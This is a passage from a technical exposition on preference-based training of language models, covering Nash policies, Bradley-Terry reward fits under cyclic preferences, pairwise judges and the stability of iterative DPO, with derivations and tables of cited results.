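How small the steps must be matters in practice. For $K$ possible answers and a uniform start, the standard bound on this update, a method called Hedge, limits any rival's win rate against the average iterate to

$$\frac12 + \frac{\beta\log K}{T} + \frac{1}{8\beta}$$

after $T$ rounds. At $\beta = 0.1$ the last term alone is 1.25, so the bound guarantees nothing, even after infinitely many rounds. With three answers and $\beta = 5$, it takes 220 rounds to guarantee that no rival wins more than 55% of the time. This is a worst-case bound, and actual policies may do better. Swamy and colleagues prove faster convergence when one option beats all the others by a clear margin, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$.

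Their experiments show this averaging. With three options and three groups of raters, each with consistent preferences, their algorithm found the Nash mixture almost exactly for a range of group sizes. When they used a reward model that they kept refitting, the policy usually settled on a single option. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot under a preference for positions slightly further around a circle. During training, the robot traced full circles. Its average behavior matched the Nash policy, but at any one time it was at a particular point on the circle. None of these experiments involved a language model. When they flipped preference labels at random, their method matched the reward model in some environments and did noticeably worse in others, which supports the earlier argument that a reward model averages out noise.

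DNO's other guarantee concerns single steps. The current policy scores exactly 1/2 on the objective that the next policy maximizes, because it ties with itself and pays no KL penalty. The maximum must be at least as high, so

$$P(\pi_{t+1} \succ \pi_t) \ge \frac12 + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1}\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

Every exact step that changes the policy therefore produces a policy that beats the previous one. Rosset and colleagues call this monotonic improvement, but a new policy can beat the previous one without being closer to the Nash policy. The table shows one exact step on the 80% cycle with $\beta = 0.1$.

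| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 60% | 30% | 10% | 59% |
| After the step | 78% | 5% | 17% | 72% |

The new policy beats the old one 56% of the time, above the guaranteed 52%, yet it is further from the uniform Nash policy and easier for a rival to beat. The guarantee does not cover the policy after the final round, since the policies can keep circling from round to round. Deploying the average iterate instead would mean storing the model from every round and choosing one at random for each answer. Rosset and colleagues consider that unrealistic and propose using validation data to choose the model from the best single round, which the theorem does not cover.

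Real updates are also inexact. Rosset and colleagues bound the expected squared distance between a learned policy and its exact target, and the bound is inversely proportional to the number of training pairs. It assumes that the network can represent the target, and it includes a constant that becomes very large if the sampled pairs rarely show where the two policies differ. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, note that a neural network may not meet either condition and that the guarantees do not carry over to the practical version. They add that even if each policy beats the previous one under the judge, benchmark scores may not rise every round.

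### Are pairwise judges more accurate?

A more direct argument for pairwise labels is that they may be more accurate. Ye and colleagues trained a BT reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. They repeated the experiment with a larger base model.

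| Base model | Labeler | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | BT reward model | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Pairwise model | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | BT reward model | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Pairwise model | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The pairwise model is 6.5 and 7 points more accurate than the BT model on reasoning, which covers math and coding. There is little difference elsewhere. On LLaMA3-8B, the reasoning error rate is 12.2% for the BT model and 5.2% for the pairwise model. The training data contained few reasoning examples, so Ye and colleagues suggest that the pairwise model may generalize better. Its lead is more impressive because they had tuned the dataset and training settings mainly for the BT model, using more than 2,000 GPU-hours.

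None of this is evidence about cycles. A scalar model that gave every correct solution a 1 and every wrong solution a 0 would get every math question right, so the BT model's mistakes can't come from its inability to represent a cycle. The pairwise model may do better because it can compare two solutions line by line and find where they diverge. Unlike the BT model, it was also trained by Ye and colleagues to name the better response in words, a task close to the next-word prediction language models learn first. They did not test either model on comparisons known to be cyclic.

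Ye and colleagues also point out that BT reward models reach only about 70% accuracy in practice, and take this as evidence that human preferences are too complicated for the BT model. But random disagreement between annotators would also limit accuracy, even if their preferences contained no cycles.

A pairwise model has another advantage when the answers change from round to round. When preferences do not fit the BT model exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on which answers the developer sampled for comparison. A pairwise model estimates each $P_{ij}$ separately, so with unlimited data its estimates do not depend on how often each pair appeared. Munos and colleagues conclude that developers can keep a pairwise model across rounds and add new data to it, whereas they must retrain a reward model. They concede that with limited data a pairwise model also becomes less accurate on unfamiliar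 answers.

### Objections to the Nash policy

A Nash policy may choose at random between answers that each lose to another. In the 80% cycle, whichever answer the policy writes, there is another that the judge prefers four times out of five. Swamy and colleagues reply that no policy can please everyone, and that randomizing at least avoids leaving the same large group dissatisfied every time. In the earlier example of three annotators whose pooled rankings form a cycle, a policy that always writes answer 1 always gives one person their first choice and another their last. The uniform policy gives each of them their first, second and third choices equally often. The average rank is the same under both policies, so randomizing is fairer but doesn't increase overall satisfaction. This defense doesn't help if the cycle comes from a single judge's own preferences, because there are no groups to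 be fair to. Even then, a Nash policy without a KL penalty never writes an answer that loses to every other answer.

Munos and colleagues add that mixtures are less sensitive to small changes in who provides the labels. In their example, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle when pooled. A policy that maximizes a BT reward always gives answer 1 if the first group makes up 32.3% of the population and the other two 33.8% each, but always gives answer 2 if the first group is slightly larger than the others. The Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time in both cases. This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed uniform reference, the BT reward would favor answer 1 over answer 2 by only about 1.2 to 1. If the reward were frozen and the reference refreshed each round, those odds would compound to about 55 to 1 after 20 rounds.

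Another objection is that win rates give too little weight to how strong a preference is. Suppose answer A beats both B and C 51% of the time, while B beats C 99% of the time. The Nash policy always writes A. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons would score B highest, because B wins 74% of its comparisons and A wins 51%. Munos and colleagues show that maximizing reward and maximizing win rate can favor different policies even if preferences fit the BT model perfectly. In their example, a policy that mixes a weak answer with an excellent one has a higher average reward than a policy that always writes a middling answer, but the middling answer wins 50.5% of comparisons. They present this as a problem for reward maximization, though someone who cares about how much better an answer is could draw the opposite conclusion.

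As a partial remedy, Ye and colleagues replace the win probability in the game with its log-odds, $\log(P_{ij}/P_{ji})$. If preferences fit the BT model, the regularized game then reduces to ordinary KL-penalized reward maximization. The change gives lopsided preferences more weight, but without a KL penalty the game still selects A in the example above, because A's log-odds against both rivals are positive. The log-odds also don't measure how much any individual cares. A BT reward model has the same limitation, since a reward gap of $\log 4$ means that 80% of labels favored one answer, and the gap would be the same if the other 20% came from people with much stronger feelings.

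## What a scalar reward keeps and loses when comparisons cycle

A reward model trained on cyclic comparisons still gives each answer one number, and so ranks the answers. The ranking depends partly on the judge and partly on which answers the developer chose to compare. This dependence is easiest to see in a single fit with unlimited data and exact minimization, where noise and unfinished training can't be the cause.

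### What the fit matches

Draw two answers independently from the sampling distribution $\mu$ and let the judge label them with probabilities $P_{ij}$. BT training chooses the rewards that minimize

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i,j}\mu_i\,\mu_j\,P_{ij}\,\log\sigma(r_i - r_j).$$

The DPO loss given earlier has the same form, so the results below also apply to one round of DPO. Write $Q_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$ for the fitted probability. The reward $r_k$ appears both in the terms where answer $k$ wins and in those where it loses. The derivative of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $1-\sigma(z)$, so

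$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_k} = -\mu_k\sum_j \mu_j\big[P_{kj}(1-Q_{kj}) - (1-P_{kj})\,Q_{kj}\big] = -\mu_k\sum_j\mu_j\,(P_{kj} - Q_{kj}).$$

At the minimum this is zero for every answer, which gives

$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{kj} = \sum_j \mu_j\,\sigma(r_k - r_j).$$

The left side is the judged win rate of answer $k$ against answers drawn from $\mu$, and the right side is the win rate the rewards predict. The fit makes the two equal for every answer, but the predicted win rate for any particular pair can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues derive this condition for DPO and prove that the solution is unique, apart from a constant added to every reward, if $\mu$ gives every answer nonzero probability.

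The right side is the same increasing function of the reward for every answer, so a BT fit ranks answers by their judged win rate against the sampling distribution. When the rewards are close together, $\sigma(z)$ is roughly $1/2 + z/4$. If the rewards also average zero under $\mu$, each reward is about four times the amount by which the answer's win rate exceeds one half.

### When the sampler doesn't matter

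Chen and colleagues prove that the DPO solution is the same for every $\mu$ if and only if the preferences fit the BT model exactly. The "if" direction holds because true BT rewards make $P_{kj} = Q_{kj}$ for every pair, so they satisfy the condition for every $\mu$.

Conversely, suppose one set of rewards solves the problem for every $\mu$. This includes any $\mu$ that splits almost all its probability evenly between answers $i$ and $j$. As the probability of the other answers goes to zero, the condition reduces to $P_{ij} = \sigma(r_i - r_j)$. The same argument works for every pair, so the rewards reproduce the whole matrix and the preferences are BT.

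More data therefore does not remove the sampler's influence. Chen and colleagues call the sampler an implicit regularizer because it selects one Bradley–Terry approximation out of many.

The ranking is more robust than the reward values. Chen and colleagues show that IPO, which uses the win rate against $\mu$ as its reward, preserves the order of any strongly transitive preferences under every sampler. With a uniform reference, DPO ranks answers the same way as IPO, so their results about IPO's ranking also apply to DPO. When preferences are transitive but not strongly transitive, no fixed sampler guarantees that a Condorcet winner ranks first. For any number of answers above two, there are transitive preferences under which the best answer can rank anywhere except last, depending on $\mu$.

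The earlier example illustrates this without a cycle. In it, A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. Under uniform sampling, B gets the highest reward. A comes first only if C makes up less than about 2% of the sampled answers, because B's advantage comes entirely from its wins over C. Chen and colleagues prove that whenever there is a Condorcet winner, some sampler puts it first, and their construction samples preferred answers more often. Choosing such a sampler requires an estimate of the preferences, and they leave how to obtain one to future work.

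### The three-answer cycle under a frozen reward

In the 80% cycle, every answer wins half its comparisons under uniform sampling, so the three rewards are equal and the model gives each answer a 50% chance of winning any comparison. A judge who chose at random would produce the same rewards. The model's average loss per comparison is 0.69, whereas predicting the judge's true probabilities would give a loss of 0.50.

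Now suppose that half the sampled answers are answer 1 and a quarter are each of the others. The earlier formulas for win rates against a policy, with $\mu$ in the policy's place, now give 50%, 42.5% and 57.5% for answers 1, 2 and 3. By symmetry the rewards have the form $(0, -x, x)$, and the condition for answer 3 is

$$0.5\,\sigma(x) + 0.25\,\sigma(2x) + 0.125 = 0.575.$$

The solution is $x \approx 0.306$, so the rewards are about 0, −0.31 and +0.31.

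| Comparison | Judge | Fitted reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 preferred to 2 | 80% | 58% |
| 2 preferred to 3 | 80% | 35% |
| 3 preferred to 1 | 80% | 58% |

The reward model predicts that answer 3 beats answer 2 about 65% of the time, but the judge prefers answer 3 only 20% of the time. The reward model ranks answer 3 first because it beats answer 1, which the developer sampled most often. With the same judge, the reward model would have ranked answer 1 first if the developer had sampled answer 2 most often, and answer 2 first if the developer had sampled answer 3 most often.

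Training a policy on the frozen reward magnifies the effect. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a uniform reference, the best policy is proportional to $\exp(r/0.1)$, which gives answer 3 a probability of about 95%, answer 1 about 4.5% and answer 2 about 0.2%. A policy that always gives answer 2 beats this one 77% of the time. The uniform starting policy was the Nash policy, so training on the reward made the policy much easier to beat.

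The size of the effect depends on the settings:

- With $\beta = 1$, the policy writes answer 3 only 44% of the time, and the best rival wins 53% of comparisons.
- Developers often sample from the reference policy itself. If the reference also writes the answers 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, the trained policy writes answer 3 about 91% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.
- If the training data always record the judge's favorite as the winner, the outer rewards grow to about ±0.53. The policy then writes answer 3 more than 99% of the time with a uniform reference and $\beta = 0.1$.

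A much smaller sampling imbalance also shifts the policy. If the sampler produces the answers 36%, 32% and 32% of the time, the rewards are only about 0, −0.05 and +0.05, but at $\beta = 0.1$ they move the policy from a uniform reference to 31%, 19% and 50%.

Uniform sampling recovers the Nash policy here only because the three margins are equal. In the earlier uneven cycle, with links of 60%, 70% and 70%, the Nash policy gives answers 1 and 2 equal probability, but a reward model fitted under uniform sampling ranks answer 2 first and answer 1 last.

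### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

To describe what the scores leave out, Huang and colleagues use a result on symmetric zero-sum games by Balduzzi and colleagues (2019). Let $s_{ij} = \log(P_{ij}/P_{ji})$ be the log-odds that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$. For a finite set of answers, give each one a score $f_i$ equal to the average of $s_{ij}$ over all $j$. The log-odds then split into two parts:

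$$s_{ij} = (f_i - f_j) + c_{ij}.$$

The difference in scores is the transitive part, which has the BT form. The remainder $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. It averages to zero over each answer's possible opponents, so it gives no answer an overall advantage. The split is unique because any other scores that leave a remainder averaging to zero for each answer can differ from $f$ only by a constant.

With three answers, the cyclic part is the same on each link and equals one third of the log-odds summed around the triangle. In the 80% cycle, the cyclic part is $\log 4$, or about 1.39, on every link, and all three scores are zero, so the preferences have no transitive part. The rewards of ±0.31 in the skewed fit therefore come entirely from the cyclic part, which uneven sampling made look like a ranking.

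The cyclic part measures how far the log-odds are from being differences of scores, and it can be nonzero without a preference cycle. In the example with A, B and C, the judge's preferences are consistent, with A first, B second and C third. But the scores are about 0.03 for A, 1.52 for B and −1.55 for C, and the cyclic part is 1.53 on each link, larger than in the 80% cycle. A three-answer preference cycle appears only when the cyclic part is large enough to outweigh the score difference on every link where that difference points the other way.

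A BT fit also differs from the transitive part of the judge's preferences, because it matches average probabilities instead of average log-odds. In the same example with uniform sampling, the BT fit predicts that A beats B 33% of the time, compared with 18% for the transitive part alone and 51% for the judge. The BT fit and the transitive part approximately agree when sampling is uniform and all the preferences are mild.

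The transitive part depends on which opponents it averages over. Huang and colleagues average uniformly over the space of vectors that represent answers. Averaging over the answers a model tends to write would give different scores, so the decomposition still requires choosing a population of opponents.

### Models that can represent the cycle

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduce the General Preference embedding Model (GPM), which represents each answer by a short vector instead of a single reward. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle with angle $\phi_i$, and the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are

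$$s_{ij} = \lambda\,\sin(\phi_i - \phi_j).$$

The network computes the scale $\lambda$ from the prompt. The model reproduces the 80% cycle when answers 1, 2 and 3 are at 240°, 120° and 0°. Each answer is then 120° ahead of the one it beats, and $\lambda = 1.6$ gives log-odds of 1.39 on every link. Swapping two answers reverses the sign of the log-odds, so their win probabilities always sum to 1 and the model has no position bias. Longer vectors add more circles, and with enough circles the model can represent any matrix of log-odds.

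Huang and colleagues designed the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model so that its score represents the transitive part of preferences and its vectors represent the cyclic part. This separation holds only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise, part of the vector term has the form of a score difference and contributes to the ranking. In one trained model with vectors of length 1, they found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), and they acknowledge that the vectors may carry some of the transitive signal. The model's prediction for a pair is still valid, but its raw score alone does not fully measure overall quality.

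#### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether trained models could represent cycles. They built the cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers to a prompt that formed a loop when different comparisons used different criteria. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. Each criterion alone ranks the answers consistently, so the cycles come from switching criteria between comparisons.

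This gave four datasets with 216 to 363 instances each. Zhang and colleagues trained a BT reward model and a GPM on each for 50 epochs, starting from Gemma-2B.

| Criteria in the cycle | BT reward model | GPM |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness | 62.4% | 100% |
| Instruction following, truthfulness, helpfulness | 61.6% | 100% |
| Instruction following, honesty, helpfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
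| Instruction following, honesty, truthfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

Only the third result fits Zhang and colleagues' description of the BT model as performing like a random guess. Any strict ranking of a three-answer cycle gets either one or two of the three comparisons right. If the test covers all the comparisons equally, random rankings average 50% and the best possible ranking scores 66.7%. On three of the four datasets, the BT model scores much closer to 66.7% than to 50%, so it appears to have learned most of what a scalar model can learn about these cycles.

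Zhang and colleagues measured the GPM's perfect accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs. The scores show that the GPM can represent these cycles, but they are weaker evidence that it would recognize a cycle on a new prompt.

Huang and colleagues ran a harder version, with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats all of them. Accuracy rose from about 50% to a plateau at 75%, and then toward 100%. A model that had found the dominant answer but was still guessing about the cycle would be expected to score 75%, since it would get the three pairs with the dominant answer right and half of the other three. A scalar model could reach at most 83%, by getting five of the six pairs right. HRC found the dominant answer faster than a GPM with four-number vectors and ended with higher accuracy. A GPM with two-number vectors failed to learn the cycle.

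#### Tests on ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues found that the GPM scored clearly higher than the BT model on RewardBench when the base model was small. With Gemma-2B, the GPM averaged 80.3% to 82.3%, depending on the vector length, while the BT model averaged 74.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the GPM averaged 91.4% to 91.9%, while the BT model averaged 90.6%.

The GPM's advantage largely disappeared when Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, where a model mostly has to pick the best of four answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, the BT model scored 70.1%, the two GPMs 70.1% and 69.7%, and the two HRC models 71.0% and 70.7%. A minor design change, removing the unit-length constraint from the larger HRC model, raised that model's average by 0.58 points, about as much as its lead over the BT model.

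Huang and colleagues also cite HRC's results on the benchmark's Ties category, which tests whether a model treats several correct answers as equally good. With Llama-3.1-8B, HRC scored 74.5% and BT 73.5%. These percentages fit a test of 102 prompts, which would make the difference a single prompt. A tie is also not a cycle, and a BT model can represent a tie by giving two answers the same reward. Like the earlier RewardBench comparison, these results give little evidence about whether real preferences have a cyclic part worth modeling.

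### Resolving the cycle or hiding it

A scalar fit arguably resolves a cycle. Under uniform sampling, it ranks answers by their average win rate, which gives the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. When no answer beats all the others, a developer who needs a ranking must use some rule to break the cycle, and average win rate at least uses every comparison.

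The rule also means that, however uneven the sampling, the fit cannot rank a Condorcet winner last or an answer that loses to every other first. Answers drawn from $\mu$ win half their comparisons against other answers drawn from $\mu$, so the $\mu$-weighted average of the win rates is always one half. A Condorcet winner's win rate is above that average, and the win rate of an answer that loses to every other is below it.

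The dependence on the sampler is sometimes desirable. If $\mu$ represents the answers that users currently receive, answer 3 in the skewed example is the most likely to improve on them, with a win rate of 57.5%. A developer replacing only an occasional answer would have good reason to choose it. But once the trained policy writes answer 3 almost all the time, that win rate is out of date, because it was measured against the earlier answers. Refitting the reward on new answers would change the ranking, while a frozen reward would keep it.

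The fit arguably hides the cycle, because the same rewards can result from very different preferences. Rewards of 0, −0.31 and +0.31 for answers 1, 2 and 3 could come from a judge with mild, consistent preferences or from the 80% cycle with answer 1 oversampled. Answer 3 beats answer 2 about 65% of the time under the consistent judge but loses to it 80% of the time in the cycle. The reward model makes identical predictions in both cases and trains the same policy.

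The sampler's weights can also be accidental. If a developer collects four texts in equal numbers, two of them paraphrases of answer 1 and the others answers 2 and 3, the result is the 50%, 25% and 25% sampler. One duplicate is therefore enough to give one answer in a symmetric cycle the highest score. The Borda count has the same problem, because adding near-copies of an option can change which option wins. But the list of candidates in an election is public, while a reward model's scores do not come with a list of the answers used to produce them.

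A developer can therefore reasonably regard the cycle as resolved only if they chose $\mu$ deliberately and still know what it was. Even then, average win rate is only one possible rule for ranking answers, and a Nash policy can favor different ones.

### What a check on triples would reveal

The usual summary statistics can miss the problem. A developer might check whether each answer's predicted win rate matches its actual win rate in the training data. An exact BT fit always passes this check because it is defined by matching those rates. In the skewed example, the reward model underestimates answer 2's win rate against answer 3 by 45 percentage points and overestimates its win rate against answer 1 by 22 points. The errors cancel because answer 2 is compared with answer 1 twice as often as with answer 3.

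Checking individual pairs would expose the errors, and checking triples would help explain them. For any three answers, add up the judge's log-odds around the loop:

$$C = s_{12} + s_{23} + s_{31}.$$

Subtracting the fitted reward differences doesn't change $C$, because those differences sum to zero around the loop. $C$ is therefore the same for every set of rewards and every sampler. It is zero for exact BT preferences and 4.16 for the 80% cycle.

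The consistent preferences among A, B and C give an even larger value, 4.60, so the developer also needs to check the direction of each preference. The judge has a preference cycle only if all three preferences point the same way around the loop.

The check requires comparisons of all three pairs in a triple, so it is impossible when the data contain only one pair per prompt. With eight answers to a prompt, judging all 28 pairs gives 56 triples to check. The developer has to query the judge or use the original comparisons, because the reward model's predictions give $C = 0$ for every triple.

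Estimating $C$ from individual labels requires repeated labels for each pair. With 25 independent labels per pair, the standard error of $C$ for an 80% cycle is about 0.87, so a true value of 4.16 would be easy to distinguish from zero. For a 60% cycle, $C$ is only 1.22 and the standard error is about 0.71, so 25 labels would often be too few to distinguish the cycle from chance. If a language-model judge outputs probabilities, each log-odds can be computed directly from them, but any position bias in those probabilities would carry over into $C$.

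## What plain iterative DPO does when the judge is intransitive

In iterative DPO, the model supplies the answers for the next round of comparisons, so each round's scores help determine the next round's. In the three-answer example, a policy that writes answer 1 too often raises the score of answer 3, which beats answer 1. The next policy writes answer 3 more often, which raises the score of answer 2. Chen and colleagues analyze when this cycling dies out and when it continues.

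### The map from one round to the next

Let $s(\mu)$ be the scores that exact DPO training fits when the compared answers come from $\mu$. As before, they reproduce every answer's judged win rate against $\mu$. With the reference refresh $\alpha$ and the on-policy share $\lambda$, the map from one policy to the next is

$$\pi_{t+1,i} \;\propto\; \pi_{t,i}^{\,\alpha}\;\pi_{{\rm ref},i}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{s_i(\mu_t)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \mu_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_0.$$

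Chen and colleagues write the same map with the scores multiplied by their inverse $\beta$. The map assumes unlimited labels, exact minimization in every round, and a model that can represent any distribution over the answers to a prompt.

The scores $s_i$ have no general formula, so the simulations solve for them numerically. IPO uses the win rate $(P\mu_t)_i$ in place of $s_i$. When DPO's scores are close together, they differ by about four times as much as the win rates, so a DPO round with coefficient $\beta$ has roughly the same effect as an IPO round with coefficient $\beta/4$.

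### Where the loop can rest

A resting point is a policy that the map leaves unchanged. Chen and colleagues show that the uniform policy is one in the three-answer example, but they do not describe DPO's resting points for other preferences. Those follow from the map. Set $\pi_{t+1} = \pi_t = \pi$ and take logarithms:

$$s_i(\mu) = \beta(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{{\rm ref},i}} + \text{constant}.$$

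With a fully refreshed reference ($\alpha = 1$), the first term on the right disappears and all the scores are equal. Equal scores predict that every answer wins half its comparisons, and the fit matches predicted to judged win rates, so every answer really does win half its comparisons against $\mu$. If the loop is also fully on-policy ($\lambda = 1$), this means

$$(P\pi)_i = \tfrac12 \quad\text{for every answer } i.$$

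No other policy can then beat $\pi$ more than half the time, so $\pi$ is a Nash policy. Conversely, any Nash policy that gives every answer some probability satisfies this equation. Such a policy is therefore a fixed point of plain iterative DPO with a refreshed reference, even though the DPO loss was not derived from a game.

Mixing in answers from a fixed source moves the resting point, because the sampling mixture $\mu$, rather than the model alone, must now be the Nash policy. For example, the uneven cycle with links of 60%, 70% and 70% has a Nash policy of 40/40/20. If half the compared answers come from a uniform source, the loop can rest only when the model writes the answers about 47%, 47% and 7% of the time. A rival that always writes answer 1 beats that model 53% of the time.

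With a fixed or partly refreshed reference, DPO and IPO rest in different places. For on-policy IPO the equation becomes

$$\pi_i \propto \pi_{{\rm ref},i}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(P\pi)_i}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

which is the regularized Nash policy with $\tau = \beta(1-\alpha)$. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024), in *COMAL*, likewise list an online version of IPO among the methods that aim for the Nash policy of the KL-regularized game. DPO instead rests where

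$$\sum_j \pi_j P_{kj} = \sum_j \pi_j\,\sigma\!\left(\beta(1-\alpha)\left[\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_{{\rm ref},k}} - \log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{{\rm ref},j}}\right]\right) \quad\text{for every } k.$$

In other words, the rewards implied by the policy's own probabilities correctly predict how often each answer beats the policy.

For the 80% cycle with a fixed 60/30/10 reference and $\beta = 1$, IPO's resting point is about 63%, 26% and 11%, and DPO's is about 63%, 18% and 19%. DPO's resting point is within a percentage point of the regularized Nash policy for $\tau = 0.25$, as expected from the factor of four. A developer who takes DPO's $\beta$ to be the penalty strength in the regularized game would therefore overestimate that penalty about fourfold.

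### Linearizing the three-answer example

A resting point is only useful if the loop moves toward it. Take the symmetric cycle with margin $a$, a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, and start slightly away from uniform, at $\pi_i = 1/3 + \delta_i$ with the $\delta_i$ summing to zero. One round changes this deviation in five steps, keeping only terms proportional to $\delta$:

1. The log-probabilities of the round's reference deviate from uniform by $3\alpha\delta$, because the slope of the logarithm at 1/3 is 3.
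2. The sampling distribution deviates by $\lambda\delta$.
3. The win rates deviate from one half by $\lambda S\delta$, where $S$ is the matrix $P$ with 1/2 subtracted from every entry. For answer 1, for example, $(S\delta)_1 = a(\delta_2 - \delta_3)$.
4. The fitted scores are four times as large, $4\lambda S\delta$.
5. The new log-probabilities deviate by $3\alpha\delta + (4\lambda/\beta)S\delta$. Converting them back to probabilities near 1/3 divides by 3.

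The result is

$$\delta' = \alpha\,\delta + \frac{4\lambda}{3\beta}\,S\delta.$$

Applying $S$ turns a deviation by 90 degrees in the plane of deviations that sum to zero and multiplies its length by $\sqrt3\,a$. The new deviation is therefore the sum of two perpendicular parts, one of relative length $\alpha$ and one of relative length $4a\lambda/(\sqrt3\,\beta)$. By Pythagoras, one round multiplies the deviation's length by the modulus

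$$\rho = \sqrt{\alpha^2 + \frac{16}{3}\,\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{\beta^2}}.$$

If $\rho$ is below 1, small deviations spiral in. If it is above 1, they spiral out. Chen and colleagues state the condition for instability as

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{16}{3}\,\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{\beta^2} \;\ge\; 1.$$

At exact equality a linear calculation can't settle the matter. For IPO the factor 16/3 becomes 1/3.

The table applies the formula to the 80% cycle ($a = 0.3$) with fully on-policy sampling.

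| Reference refresh α | β | Modulus per round | Rounds per revolution | Small deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 4 | shrink |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 6.6 | shrink |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.14 | 9.6 | grow |
| 1 | 1 | 1.22 | 10.4 | grow |
| 1 | 10 | 1.002 | 91 | grow |
| 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 | 4 | grow |

With a fixed reference and $\beta = 1$, the loop converges quickly, with ten rounds reducing a small deviation from uniform to under 3% of its original size. The exact map also converges from much further away. A policy that starts out almost always writing answer 3 writes the three answers 41%, 17% and 42% of the time after three rounds, and is within two percentage points of uniform after ten.

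With a fully refreshed reference, the iteration never settles. The first term in the condition is then already 1, so any cycle and any on-policy sampling push the modulus above 1. A larger $\beta$ slows the spiral but doesn't stop it. A deviation grows more than sevenfold per revolution at $\beta = 1$ and by about a quarter at $\beta = 10$.

At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO fails to converge for mild cycles even with a fixed reference. The threshold is $a = \sqrt3 \times 0.1/4 \approx 0.043$, which corresponds to a judge that prefers each answer to the next 54.3% of the time. DPO still converges for a 54% cycle, with a modulus of 0.92, but not for a 55% cycle. IPO with the same coefficient converges for cycles up to about 67%.

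These figures assume that the judge's labels are random. If the loop always records the judge's favorite as the winner, the margin is 0.5 for every cycle, and a fixed reference is stable only if $\beta$ is above about 1.15. At $\beta = 0.1$ the modulus is 11.5.

### How much depends on exact training

The numbers for $\beta = 0.1$ assume that each round trains all the way to the minimum, which a real run may never do. Suppose instead that each round starts from the latest policy and covers a fraction $\eta$ of the distance to the minimum, measured in log-probabilities. For the 80% cycle with a fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, the squared modulus becomes $(1-\eta)^2 + 48\eta^2$, which is below 1 only if $\eta$ is less than about 4%. A loop that trains only lightly in each round could therefore be stable even though the exact map is strongly unstable. With a refreshed reference, the squared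 modulus is $1 + 48\eta^2$, which is above 1 for every $\eta > 0$, so stopping early only slows the outward spiral.

This is a simple model of unfinished training. Real gradient steps don't cover the same fraction for every pair of answers, and training on one prompt changes the model's answers to others. The condition is best read as a guide to the direction of each setting's effect. These formulas aren't enough to predict the round at which a particular language model would start to cycle.

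### From local instability to a cycle of policies

The linear calculation shows that policies near the uniform policy move away from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the policies keep oscillating, but they do not prove that the policies settle into a repeating orbit, called a limit cycle.

The loop cannot leave the uniform policy and settle at a different one, by a short argument that the cited work does not give. With a uniform reference and $\alpha$ below 1, the more probable answers at a resting point must have higher scores, and the fit gives higher scores to answers with higher win rates. In a symmetric cycle, no uneven policy can satisfy both conditions. If the model writes answer 1 most often, then 2, then 3, answer 2 has the lowest win rate although it is second in probability. If the order is 1, 3, 2, answer 3 has a higher win rate than answer 1 although it is less probable.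 The other orders are rotations of these two. The uniform policy is therefore the only resting point, so a loop that cannot approach it never settles. It might repeat exactly, drift around a ring or move irregularly.

The table shows the orbit of the exact map for the 80% cycle with $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed uniform reference and on-policy sampling.

| After round | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
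| Start | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 1 | 31% | 19% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| 4 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

From round 4 on, the model writes one answer almost every time and switches each round to the answer that beats it, so the pattern repeats every three rounds. When the policy nearly always writes one answer, the next round favors the answer that beats it by roughly a million to one, and a small change in the policy hardly alters this result. This example therefore has a limit cycle that attracts nearby policies. With $\beta = 1$ and a refreshed reference, the spiral grows much more slowly, and the linear formula can't be used to determine its final form.

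Comparing each model only with its predecessor would be misleading in this run. From round 5 on, every new model beats the previous one about 80% of the time, loses to the model from two rounds earlier about 80% of the time, and ties with the one from three rounds earlier.

### Why averages can converge when the last policy does not

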